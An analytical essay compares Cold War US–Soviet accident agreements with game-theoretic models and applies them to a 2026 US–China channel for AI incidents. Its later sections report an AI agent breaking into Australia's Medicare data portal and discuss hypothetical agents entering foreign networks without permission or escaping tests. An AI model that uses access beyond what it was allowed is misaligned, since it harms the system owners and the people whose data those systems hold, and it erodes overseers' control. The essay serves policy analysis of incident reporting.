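The hot line best supports the thesis that mishaps were easier to agree on than weapons. According to the Stanley Center (2020), earlier attempts at arms control had been "discouraging and fruitless", but Moscow accepted the American working paper of 12 December 1962 within four months, and the two governments signed in June 1963. Later agreements took longer. The naval agreement took just over four years from proposal to signature, and the agreement on risk reduction centers took about five. The SALT agreements also took about five years from the first approaches, but only about two and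 a half from the opening of the talks.

Most of the delay in reaching the naval agreement and creating the centers came before negotiations began. Moscow left the American proposal for naval talks unanswered for more than two and a half years, and the debate over the centers stayed mainly within Washington until the 1985 Geneva summit. Once the delegations met, they finished in days, which no weapons negotiation ever did. If a shared fear of collisions had been as strong a motive as the thesis suggests, Moscow would presumably have answered the proposal in 1968.

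The accident agreements also required less. None of the four required either side to give up any weapons, whereas under the INF Treaty the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch.

Neither country has withdrawn from any of the four agreements, and Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* lists the hot line as still in force. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three treaties that have been abandoned: the INF Treaty, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights. The four agreements' survival may be less impressive than it looks, because an agreement can last when it restricts neither side. The United States left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned, and the 1973 agreement bans nothing so specific.

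A better test of an agreement is whether the two sides kept using it when relations were bad, as they were in 1980. In January, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering SALT II, and the treaty never came into force. In May, the American naval delegation still went to Moscow for the annual review of the Incidents at Sea Agreement.

The events of 1987 are harder to reconcile with the thesis that mishaps were easier to agree on than weapons. On 10 September Reagan's advisers argued about how much inspection the INF Treaty should require and whether the new Soviet leaders meant to keep it. Five days later the two governments signed the agreement on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which set up only modest offices for messages about accidents. In December Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles.

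Vaynman thinks the doubts on both sides probably helped the two countries reach agreements. Drawing on data covering about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, she argues that political upheaval in one country makes agreements more likely because its rival becomes less sure of what to expect. If the rival had been certain the country would cheat, it is now willing to risk an agreement, provided it can send inspectors. A rival that had relied on an informal understanding becomes less confident and wants a written agreement with light monitoring. The INF Treaty fits the first case. The accident agreements have the light monitoring of the second, but they don't fit it well because three of them came when relations were improving.

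### Common aversions and common interests

The best account of why accidents might be different from weapons comes from the political scientist Arthur Stein. In *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), he identified two situations in which governments that care only about their own interests would bind themselves to rules.

In a dilemma of common interests, both sides would be better off if both held back, but each does better still by breaking the deal. As a result, two countries may both arm even though both would prefer that neither did. To avoid this, they need what Stein calls collaboration, which means defining cheating and having a way to catch it quickly. He gives the SALT agreements as an example.

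In a dilemma of common aversions, both sides want to avoid one particular outcome and have more than one way to do so. Drivers want to avoid a head-on crash, and it does not matter whether everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right. They need only coordinate on a rule, so that each knows what the other will do. Nobody has to police the rule, because a driver who breaks it puts himself in danger. Stein points out that pilots and air traffic controllers who share no other language similarly use English. The special signals that the two navies drew up for launching aircraft served the same purpose.

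Coordination can still be slow, because the two sides may prefer different rules. At a crossroads one car has to wait, and each driver would rather it were the other. Stein notes that a rule can favour the same driver every time, as in his example of letting Cadillacs go before Volkswagens, and calls this "coordination for the powerful". The dispute over fixed distances at sea was of this kind. Either rule would have reduced collisions, but the stronger navy got the one it preferred. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces to Schelling the general point that rivals who would both gain from a deal still compete over its terms.

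Captains whose ships harass each other are also playing a game of chicken. When a Soviet destroyer crossed a carrier's bow, each captain wanted the other to turn, and the worst result for both was that neither did. Stein says in a note that the sensible compromise of both keeping clear does not enforce itself, because each captain can gain by pressing on if he is confident the other will give way. The parties then need assurances, as they do in arms control. This helps explain why the naval agreement was the only one of the four with a procedure for complaints and a yearly meeting to review them.

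### Limiting missiles and giving notice

Suppose the United States and the Soviet Union agree to limit their missiles. The table gives the value of each outcome, first for the United States and then for the Soviet Union, on a scale where 4 is best.

| | Soviet Union complies | Soviet Union cheats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States complies | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States cheats | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

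If the Soviet Union complies, the United States gets 3 by complying and 4 by secretly building more missiles. If the Soviet Union cheats, the United States gets 0 by complying and 1 by cheating. The Soviet Union faces the same choice, so each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Without a way to catch cheating, both cheat and get 1, when both could have had 3 by complying. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

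A rule to give notice of accidents works differently. Let *p* be the chance in any year of an ambiguous event, such as a stray missile, and *L* the loss that a government would suffer in a nuclear war. Let *q* be the chance that the other side misreads the event and starts a war if it hears nothing, and *r* the same chance if it receives a notice. The rule also has a yearly cost, *c*, in secrets given away. A government gains by following the rule when

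*p*(*q* − *r*)*L* > *c*

Nobody knows the real values, but suppose for illustration that *p* is 0.1, *q* is 0.01, *r* is 0.002 and *L* is 1,000,000. Notice then cuts the yearly chance of war by 0.1 × 0.008, or 0.0008. Multiplied by *L*, that is a benefit of 800, so the government should send notices only if the harm from revealing secrets is less than 800.

The formula doesn't depend on whether the other side also sends notices. An American notice protects Americans by making a Soviet attack on them less likely. It also protects Soviet citizens, so each government gains another 800 when the other sends notices. The next table includes this gain and assumes the same numbers for both governments.

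| Who sends notices | Net gain to one government if *c* is 50 | Net gain if *c* is 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both governments | 1,550 | 600 |
| Only this government | 750 | −200 |
| Only the other government | 800 | 800 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If a side loses little by giving up secrecy, it does better to send notices whatever the other side does. If the loss is 1,000, both sides would be better off with the rule than without it, but each does best by staying silent while the other reports. This is again a prisoners' dilemma, and the rule needs a way to catch cheats, just as a limit on missiles does. If the loss is above 1,600, both sides would be worse off even if both obeyed the rule. A measure against accidents can therefore be as hard to agree on as a limit on weapons, depending on how much the sides lose by giving up secrecy.

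Submarines are the clearest case. A rule requiring submerged submarines to signal whenever they came near each other would have prevented some dangerous collisions between boats carrying nuclear weapons. But a missile submarine is useful because nobody can find it, and a submarine following one must also stay hidden, so a single signal could undo weeks of work. The Americans would have lost the most from such a rule, which helps explain why they kept submerged encounters out of the naval agreement. Even with the rule in place, neither government could have told whether a silent submarine was breaking it or was simply somewhere else.

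Negotiators could limit how much military information an agreement required each side to reveal. The 1988 agreement on missile launches, for example, lets a government give only the general area of a submarine launch.

The formula may also explain why governments said so little once a false alarm was over. By then the other side had either reacted or not, so notifying it could remove only the small danger that remained, and even modest embarrassment outweighed that benefit.

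Colin Gray, a strategist sceptical of arms control, would have disliked these tables. In *An Approach to Naval Arms Control* (Gray, 1989) he complains that theorists write about "Country A" and "Country B" as if it made no difference who owned the weapons. The model assumes, for example, that each government cares about its own losses. Stein shows that a government that cares only about doing better than its rival sees no point in a missile deal, because the gap between the two sides is zero whether both comply or both cheat. Such a government would not give up even the smallest secret to prevent a war in which both sides lost 1,000,000, because that would also leave a gap of zero. Neither government cared only about the gap, but both cared about it to some extent. In *Realism, Liberalism, and Strategic Choice*, the opening chapter of his 1990 book, Stein argues that this competition makes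 limits on arms even harder to reach than the prisoners' dilemma implies.

### The premises against the record

Neither side gained from an accident itself, although a government can gain a good deal from its opponent's accident. It may learn where the opponent's radars are weak or recover a lost bomb from the seabed, and it can tell the world that its opponent is careless. Joseph Nye, a political scientist, argued in 1987 that the two governments had gone through "nuclear learning", and that they had drawn more similar lessons about keeping control of their weapons than about how many weapons deterrence required. The hot line, which they set up within a year of the Cuban missile crisis, is good evidence for his argument.

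The measures left the military balance alone, largely because the negotiators had removed whatever would have changed it. They dropped fixed distances, jointly staffed crisis centers, and limits on where missile submarines could patrol. The measures' neutrality was therefore a result of the negotiations, and it does not show that rivals have nothing to lose on the subject of accidents.

One explanation for why mishaps were easier to agree on than weapons is that breaches were either visible or not worth committing. This is true of encounters at sea, where both crews watched what happened, and of missile tests, because satellites detect unannounced launches. It is also true of safeguards on a government's own weapons. Nobody else can inspect them, but this makes little difference because a government that neglects them endangers itself first. The explanation does not fit the central duty of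 the 1971 agreement, which was to notify the other side of dangerous incidents. Moscow could not know what American radars had seen, and Washington did not learn of Petrov's alarm until the 1990s. Both governments kept silent in such cases, which was often convenient and which the other side could not detect.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that for a limit on weapons to work, each side must see enough to catch the other cheating but also keep enough hidden to feel safe. Often no amount of inspection meets both conditions, because inspectors who can find a hidden missile can also find out how best to attack the base. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. During the Cold War, most agreements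 covered only weapons that each side could monitor for itself.

Their theory explains some of the dates in the table better than the thesis does. The SALT agreements of 1972 relied on satellites for verification and took two and a half years of talks. The INF Treaty needed inspectors and took six years. The accident agreements needed no inspectors, and the delegations settled most of them quickly once they met. If the theory is right, accidents were easy to negotiate about mainly because neither country had to open its bases to foreign inspectors, and shared fear mattered less. The theory doesn't explain why the naval talks took so long to begin.

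Some things are much easier to see than others, even without inspectors. Between the world wars the great powers limited the size and number of their warships. Coe and Vaynman call this the most successful arms control of the period, because spies could reliably check it. But Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) cites a historian who found that Japan broke the rules systematically and that the United States missed most of the violations. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were also about 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit. Both accounts may be right, since a spy can count battleships in a dockyard more easily than he can check their tonnage. It is also easier to tell that a destroyer has cut across a carrier's bow than that a ship is over its tonnage limit.

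**Professionals could run the measures out of public view.** Naval officers handled complaints between themselves, and the coded messages of 1976 stayed secret for decades. Arms limitation had no such privacy. As late as 2021, when President Joe Biden extended New START for five years, the Republican leader in the Senate, Mitch McConnell, complained that Biden "gave it up for free", according to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, published by CSBA, a Washington defence research group. Privacy protected the naval reviews in 1980, but the centers came about because senators campaigned for them in public.

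All four agreements came into force on signature, without a Senate vote, so they could not stall in the Senate as SALT II did. This is only a limited explanation of why they were easier to agree on, because Congress also approved weapons agreements. The Senate approved the missile defence treaty of 1972 by 88 votes to 2 and the INF Treaty by 93 to 5. The interim agreement on offensive missiles was not a treaty, and both houses approved it by resolution. The explanation also applies only to the American side, since no Soviet leader had to worry about losing a vote in parliament.

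The 1973 agreement helps show which of these five premises matter most, because it had some of the supposed advantages and still produced very little. A handful of people negotiated it in more secrecy than any of the other agreements, and the Senate had no vote on it. Both governments sincerely wanted to avoid nuclear war. But the Soviet draft would have changed the balance in Europe, so the Americans insisted on removing most of its content. Secrecy and the lack of a Senate vote evidently could not make up for a proposal that shifted the balance, so the premise about the balance explains most of why mishaps were easier to agree on than weapons.

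### Would an attacker send the same message?

A government that had just launched a surprise attack would have good reason to call it an accident. If the other side knows this, it may ignore a true notice, and then *r* is no lower than *q* and the notice is worthless. Even partial disbelief can greatly reduce the gain from a notice. If *r* in the example were 0.0095 instead of 0.002, the gain would fall from 800 to 50, barely enough to offset the harm from revealing even the least sensitive secrets.

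Suppose that in 1978 an American satellite detects one missile rising from a Soviet submarine, and the officers on duty put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100. A message then arrives from Moscow saying that a crew has made a mistake. If an attacker and an honest government would both be certain to send that message, the officers learn nothing from it. But an honest government would be taken by surprise and might manage to send it in time in only half of cases, while an attacker would have it ready. In that case, the message should raise the officers' estimate of the chance of an attack to nearly 2 in 100.

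This objection holds for bare assurances, but a useful notice includes a claim that the other side can check and that an attacker could not make true. If Moscow says it has launched only one missile, which will fall into the sea at a stated place, American officers can track it and watch for a second launch, and the message becomes more credible with each minute that none appears.

Notice given before a test is more convincing still, because an attacker who announced a launch as a test would prompt the other side to point its sensors at the launch site at the announced time. If Moscow has announced every test for ten years, an unannounced launch will worry American officers more than it would have before. Their added worry is useful if the launch is hostile, but it is dangerous if someone simply forgot to send the notice.

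### Risk as a threat

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling raised a deeper difficulty when he described "the threat that leaves something to chance". No leader can convincingly threaten to destroy the world over one city, since everyone knows he would rather lose the city. But he can take a step that makes war a little more likely, such as putting his bombers on alert, and leave his opponent to back down before something goes wrong. The threat works because an accident could happen, so a government that relies on such threats does not want the danger to be too small.

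The American alert of October 1973 was a threat that relied on the risk of an accident. A leader can gain from that risk while hoping that no accident occurs, so such threats are consistent with the premise that nobody gains from an accident.

The four agreements mostly leave nuclear threats alone. None of them forbids a nuclear alert or requires notice of one. They deal with events that nobody ordered, which is partly why both governments could accept them. It also means that they do little about inadvertent war.

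The naval agreement is a partial exception, because the two navies gave up simulated attacks, which were deliberate. Such a threat is useful to a government only while the government controls it, and at sea much of the control lay with captains and pilots. A president can cancel an alert the morning after ordering it, but a pilot who misjudges his height by ten metres crashes before anyone can intervene. Both governments could therefore gain by barring their officers from taking this kind of risk while keeping the option of taking larger ones themselves.

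### Easy because they asked for little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raise the more damaging objection that governments may keep their treaties because they sign only those that are easy to keep. They were answering scholars impressed by how well governments comply, and they compare relying on that record to judging school orchestras by the number of wrong notes. An orchestra that has stopped rehearsing may still make few mistakes if it has switched to simpler pieces.

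An agreement can be called shallow if it requires governments to do little that they would not have done anyway, and deeper the more it requires them to change. As an agreement gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying, so deterring cheating takes heavier punishment. In one model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent survives if each side can punish cheating for two periods. Beyond a cut of about 37 per cent, even permanent punishment is not enough.

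None of the four accident agreements sets a penalty for violations. On this argument, the lack of penalties shows how little the agreements required. The safeguards clause in the 1971 agreement is a clear example. Downs and colleagues do set aside the hot line and the launch notices, "however valuable", because neither limits any weapon.

But Downs and his colleagues find that the early limits on weapons were shallow too. The interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. SALT II would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent. They consider the INF Treaty deeper, though they warn that the Soviet Union was changing so fast that nobody can say what it would have done without the treaty. So the contrast between mishaps and weapons is partly one between shallow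 and deep agreements. On either subject, shallow agreements were within reach and deep ones were hard, as the supporters of joint crisis centers found out.

This rule seems better than the original thesis, but even a shallow accident agreement can be valuable because the loss it guards against is so large. In the numerical example, a government gives up 50 and gains 800. Some of the accident agreements were also deeper in parts. American and Soviet pilots changed how they flew, and the number of incidents at sea fell. A shallow limit on weapons is less valuable, since a ceiling set above what both sides intend to build changes almost nothing they do, although it may make their plans easier to predict.

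Schelling would not have measured agreements by their depth in any case. According to the historian James Cameron, Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since the early 1970s. He had liked the 1972 agreements because he thought the purpose of arms control was to make war less likely, and a freeze could do more to achieve that than a cut.

### Rivalry under the heading of accidents

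The thesis also overlooks that governments can use accident agreements to seek an advantage. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes people who want arms control to get rid of weapons from those who want a more stable balance and those who want an advantage over a dangerous opponent. Semenov's April 1970 list of measures against accidents came with limits on submarine patrols, which would have mattered more to a navy that depended on bases far from home, and with the proposal on provocative attack, which was aimed at China. McNamara's 1967 missile defence was meant partly to stop an accidental launch, but Soviet planners had to consider what other launches it might stop.

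Gray adds that the value of any agreement depends on the state of the rivalry. He argues that the better relations that make arms control possible also make it less important, and he judged its overall effect "modestly unhelpful". Three of the four agreements do date from the best years of détente, but his argument applies less to ships than to missiles. Fleets meet more often and crews are more nervous when relations are bad, so a rule that officers learned in 1972 could be more useful to them in 1983.

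The accident talks usually survived US–Soviet rivalry because the negotiators could separate the useful parts from the rest. For example, the duty to report a stray missile made just as much sense without the clauses on provocative attack. The Soviet treaty against nuclear use could not be usefully divided in this way, because its value to Moscow lay in a promise that NATO could not accept.

Competition did more harm after the agreements were in force, when one side had an accident and the other had to decide how to react. After the quarrel over Brezhnev's message about the 1979 NORAD alarm, it was harder to argue in Washington for telling Moscow about the next alarm, because the report might turn up in a Soviet speech. The friendly American response to Gorbachev's message about K-219 made it a little easier for a Soviet leader to report the next accident.

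## Using the agreements as a model for AI incidents between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel to tell each other about AI incidents. Each government announced the channel in a single sentence, which left nearly every practical question open. The US–Soviet agreements suggest answers to some of these. The American and Chinese navies have been trying parts of the same approach since 1998, with mixed results.

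### Two announcements of one channel

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel to Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September. The proposal left out American export controls on AI chips, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI during a round of trade talks. The US–Soviet channels, by contrast, came out of talks between diplomats and military officers.

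President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then announced the results in its own words. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Both texts also announce a dialogue on the technology's "risks and benefits", with the next exchange "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said the two sides had agreed to use the term SI. The Chinese text still uses AI.

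Neither announcement defines an incident. Bessent has said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Taken literally, this resembles the 1971 agreement's duty to report an accident with one's own nuclear weapon, but leaves out its duty to report something unexplained on one's own radar. A Chinese power company that found an unexplained intruder in its network would have no agreed way to ask Washington about it.

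The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected the meeting to advance the dialogue and the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards, though, he spoke mainly about military AI. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

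The Chinese accounts are more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports an intention to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. In Xinhua's Russian-language report of the same day, Xi calls for preventing AI risks and keeping AI under human control. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips remained unresolved.

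It is unclear whether officials held the separate exchange promised for November. As of early December, neither government appeared to have announced who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what would follow an alert. They also had not explained how the military promise would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. That promise resembles the 1973 agreement more than the others because it states an intention that the other side has little means of checking. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

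The September statements also promised a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen, of a Beijing research group, saw such mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". But if both channels open, officials will need to know which one to use when, for example, a military drone's software fails near a warship.

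### What the proposals borrow

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military craft, modelled on the naval agreement of 1972. A software fault might make an autonomous boat do something its owners had not foreseen, and the other side might think they had ordered it.

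Suppose in 2028 an uncrewed American patrol boat turns across the bow of a Chinese frigate in the South China Sea. The frigate's captain cannot tell whether an officer in Hawaii ordered the turn. An agreement could require the boat to carry a mark showing that nobody is aboard, to signal before it turns, and to broadcast a radio frequency the captain can use to reach a person. The two navies could compare the boat's logs with the frigate's radar plot at a yearly review.

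A Chinese captain who meets an uncrewed American boat would also like to know how it will react to him, which is harder to arrange. If the Americans tell him that it always gives way at 500 metres, he can force it to move wherever he likes by approaching it. If they tell him nothing, he has to guess. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, each captain could at least assume that the other wanted to stay alive, but an uncrewed boat has nobody aboard whose life is at risk.

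Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, regards the new channel as a confidence-building measure because it would not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of AI power or come with any means of verification. The US–Soviet accident agreements shared this feature, which best explains why they were possible. She also points out that China sees AI as a danger to the security of the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. The difference will matter when officials from the two countries define an incident. If an American chatbot gave millions of Chinese users a banned account of the 1989 Tiananmen killings, Beijing might call that a serious incident even though Washington would consider the answer correct.

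Godek and Elmgren, also in 2026, proposed an AI Risk and Incident Dialogue, whose name suggests that it would combine general talks with incident reports. The experience of the 1987 centers supports keeping the two separate. The centers' staff could keep sending notices when relations were bad partly because they had no authority to discuss the disputes of the time. Washington and Beijing have at least announced their dialogue and their channel as separate arrangements.

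Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, write that the two governments "need a habit of talking". The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers exchanged messages regularly because arms treaties required it, but no AI treaty exists to require regular messages on a new channel. If the channel carries only serious incidents, it may go unused for months, and the people on duty will forget how to use it. The two governments would have to create routine messages, such as a daily test, a short report on each closed case, and advance notice of large cyber exercises that could spread to other countries' networks.

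### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have already had channels that existed only on paper. In January 1998 Secretary of Defense William Cohen and Defence Minister Chi Haotian signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provides for yearly meetings and working groups on safety at sea. It copied the annual review from the 1972 US–Soviet naval agreement, but not the rules of conduct that gave American and Soviet officers something specific to review. The two governments also set up a direct line between their presidents in 1998.

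On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military office. Hot lines exist for events like this, when one side urgently wants to explain an accident to the other. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin, but Jiang did not take a call from him for a week.

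On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 110 kilometres from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The damaged American aircraft made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its crew of twenty-four for eleven days. In the first hours, American officials, including the ambassador in Beijing, called their Chinese contacts and got no answer.

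Some of this silence was probably deliberate, since refusing a call is a way to show anger. Chinese officials may also have avoided the phone because answering would have meant saying something before the leadership had settled on a position. Both explanations suggest that notification has an advantage over consultation between these two countries, because an official can read a written notice without having to accept or answer it. If Washington had sent a Chinese duty office a page of facts about the EP-3, Beijing could have learned what the American pilot reported while remaining publicly furious.

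China has also used the meetings to show displeasure. It cancelled that year's maritime consultations in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. The US Navy went ahead with its 1980 meeting in Moscow partly because it had complaints to deliver in person, whereas China may have felt it had less to lose by cancelling.

### The case against copying 1972

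After each bad encounter with the Chinese navy, some American writers proposed a similar agreement with China to the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Pedrozo argued against this in 2012, partly because it would give China's navy the Soviet navy's former status as an equal of the U.S. Navy. He also thought it would not address the real dispute. China claims a right to restrict foreign military surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from the coast, while the United States treats those waters as open to all navies. American and Soviet admirals had disagreed about how close their ships could come to each other, but both accepted that the other's ships could operate in the same waters.

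Another difficulty is that rules for warships and military aircraft would not bind civilian crews, even if they work closely with their government. Two of the five Chinese vessels that surrounded the American surveillance ship USNS Impeccable south of Hainan in March 2009 were fishing trawlers.

The objection about standing is weaker now that China has more warships than the United States. Safety rules are also useful when the two sides disagree about the law, just as two drivers who each claim the right of way still benefit from a rule about braking. The two governments seem to have accepted this reasoning, since they adopted a memorandum in November 2014 with rules for ships that meet at sea and added rules for aircraft in 2015. Because the memorandum is not binding, it avoided most of the symbolism that Pedrozo disliked while keeping much of the practical content of the 1972 agreement.

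Its results are poor, at least by the American count. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. That June a Chinese destroyer had crossed about 150 yards ahead of USS Chung-Hoon in the Taiwan Strait. China blames American patrols near its coast, and the Pentagon's figures depend on what American crews chose to report. Still, risky encounters were continuing nine years after the two countries agreed on the rules.

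The most likely reason is that China wants the patrols to stop. In 1972 the US and Soviet navies each wanted to keep watching the other, so both gained from doing it safely. A captain trying to drive the other side away has less use for a rule that makes its patrols safer, because the danger is part of the pressure to leave. The same limit will apply to AI. A channel between the two governments can help when a company's agent strays into a foreign network, since neither government wanted it there, but it will do little about intrusions that one government has ordered.

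### Craft with nobody aboard

On 14 March 2023 two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. According to the US military, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone before one struck its propeller, and the operators had to bring it down in the water. Russia denied any contact and said the drone had been heading for an area Russia had closed because of its war in Ukraine. The two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day.

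The 1972 agreement does not clearly cover such an encounter, because its first article defines an aircraft as a "manned" military craft. The Russian pilots were flying aircraft under this definition, but their duty to be careful when approaching American aircraft did not clearly extend to a drone. An uncrewed warship would raise a similar problem, because the definition of a warship requires a crew under naval discipline. Norway and Russia have fixed this problem in their own agreement, but the American text still has the 1972 definitions.

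The lack of a crew can make an incident easier to contain but also more likely to happen. Nobody died over the Black Sea, which made it easier for Washington to limit itself to a protest. But a pilot may take a risk with a drone that he would not take with an aircraft carrying twelve people. The drone's camera also recorded the fighters' passes, and the Americans released the video two days later. At an annual review, such footage would be better evidence than two captains' memories.

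In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater glider from the water in the South China Sea while the ship that had launched it was trying to recover it. China said its sailors had found an unidentified device and picked it up to keep navigation safe. It returned the glider five days later. Rules of conduct for such craft would need to state whether a drifting one is a vessel, equipment or lost property. Each government would also have to mark its craft, but will not want to mark those it uses for spying.

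### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

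Australia is one of America's closest allies, and officials of the two countries talk every day, so the lack of a hot line between the capitals can hardly explain a delay of about three months. A hot line connects governments, but the best evidence of what an AI agent did is in its developer's records.

Suppose that in 2027 an agent from the same company breaks into the portal of a health insurer in a Chinese province. The table applies the main duty in each US–Soviet agreement to that case.

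| Duty | Who would act | What would trigger it | How fast | Cost in secrecy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To notify (1971) | The company tells Washington, which tells Beijing | The company finds that its agent entered a Chinese system without permission | Within a day of the discovery | Shows what the agent can do and how the company monitors it |
| To follow rules of conduct (1972) | The company, before anything goes wrong | Any work in which an agent could reach outside systems | No message needed | Small, unless the other side wants proof of compliance |
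| To consult (1973) | Senior officials of both governments | Either side thinks the breach may be an attack | Days, if both agree to talk | Depends on what each side asks |
| To keep a permanent channel open (1987) | Duty officers in both capitals | Any notice or question | Minutes to send, longer to pass on | Small for a standard form |

Rules of conduct would do the most good if companies followed them, because they would prevent breaches. They might require a developer to cut an agent off from the internet during risky tests and to make it identify itself to any system it contacts. Compliance would be harder to check than it was at sea, where naval officers could watch each other's ships. Nobody in Beijing can see how an American company sets up a test, so China could not complain until an agent had escaped.

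Consultation suits slower questions, such as how each country tests its models. It would be a poor first step after a breach, because officials would meet before either side had the facts. An agreement should therefore focus on notification, setting out that duty in detail and providing a permanent channel for it.

### Getting the facts out of a company

Under the 1971 agreement, each government owned the weapons it had to report on, so it could comply by giving orders to its own officers. In an AI agreement, the US government would be promising to report incidents it may not know about. That promise would accomplish little unless the government first required American developers to report incidents to it, and China did the same with its own developers.

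A developer has strong reasons not to report a breach. In the notice formula, the company would bear much of the cost, through lawsuits, lost customers and exposed trade secrets, while most of the benefit would go to the populations of two countries. Reporting might also mean confessing to a crime under Chinese law. A domestic rule would probably need to penalize concealment and give some protection to companies that report promptly. For example, Washington could pass on the facts without naming the company.

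The government also has secrets to protect. If an American intelligence agency discovered the breach by watching Chinese networks, an accurate notice would reveal the surveillance. Officials can avoid this by basing the notice on the developer's records and leaving out how they first heard of the breach.

### What would count as an incident

Under a test copied from the 1971 agreement, a breach would qualify only if it could create a risk of war. The Australian breach would fail that test, since even the prime minister thought its direct effects were minor. Nearly every other incident before a serious one would fail it too.

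A factual trigger would work better. The two governments could require a notice whenever an AI agent enters, without permission, a computer system that runs a government service, hospital, bank, power grid or military network in the other country. A breach of a public health insurer's portal would qualify even if it did no harm. A junior official could apply the rule at any hour. The list would still miss some incidents, such as an agent stealing from a private laboratory, but the two governments could add items later, as the 1987 agreement allows.

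The trigger also has to be narrow enough to keep the number of notices manageable. If it covered every failed attempt to guess a password, duty officers might receive thousands of notices a day and could easily overlook an important one.

A US–China list of AI incidents should include interference with nuclear warning or command systems from the start. Article 3 of the 1971 agreement covers such interference without specifying its cause, so it could already apply between Washington and Moscow if an AI agent were responsible, but Washington and Beijing have no such agreement.

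### An honest report or a cover story

A government caught spying on a Chinese insurer would have an incentive to blame a runaway AI agent. Chinese officials know this, so they will doubt any such explanation. A network intrusion also leaves less conclusive evidence than a stray missile, because spies can rent the same servers as a company and run the same software.

An explanation that an intrusion was accidental can be more credible if it comes before the other side complains. Suppose there are 100 intrusions from American servers, of which 70 are espionage and 30 are stray AI agents. Companies find 12 of the stray agents and report them before the Chinese notice anything. A spy has little reason to confess to an operation nobody has discovered, so only 1 of the 70 espionage cases produces a false early report. Beijing then receives 13 early reports, of which 12 are true. If the Americans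 instead wait until Beijing complains, and then blame a stray agent every time, only 30 of 100 explanations will be true. The numbers are invented, but the difference in credibility is real and gives an honest government a good reason to report early.

A notice can also contain useful, easily checked facts, such as when the agent entered, the addresses of the servers and the passwords it obtained. The insurer's engineers could compare these with their own records and shut the agent out. Spies would be reluctant to provide the same details because they could expose their other operations.

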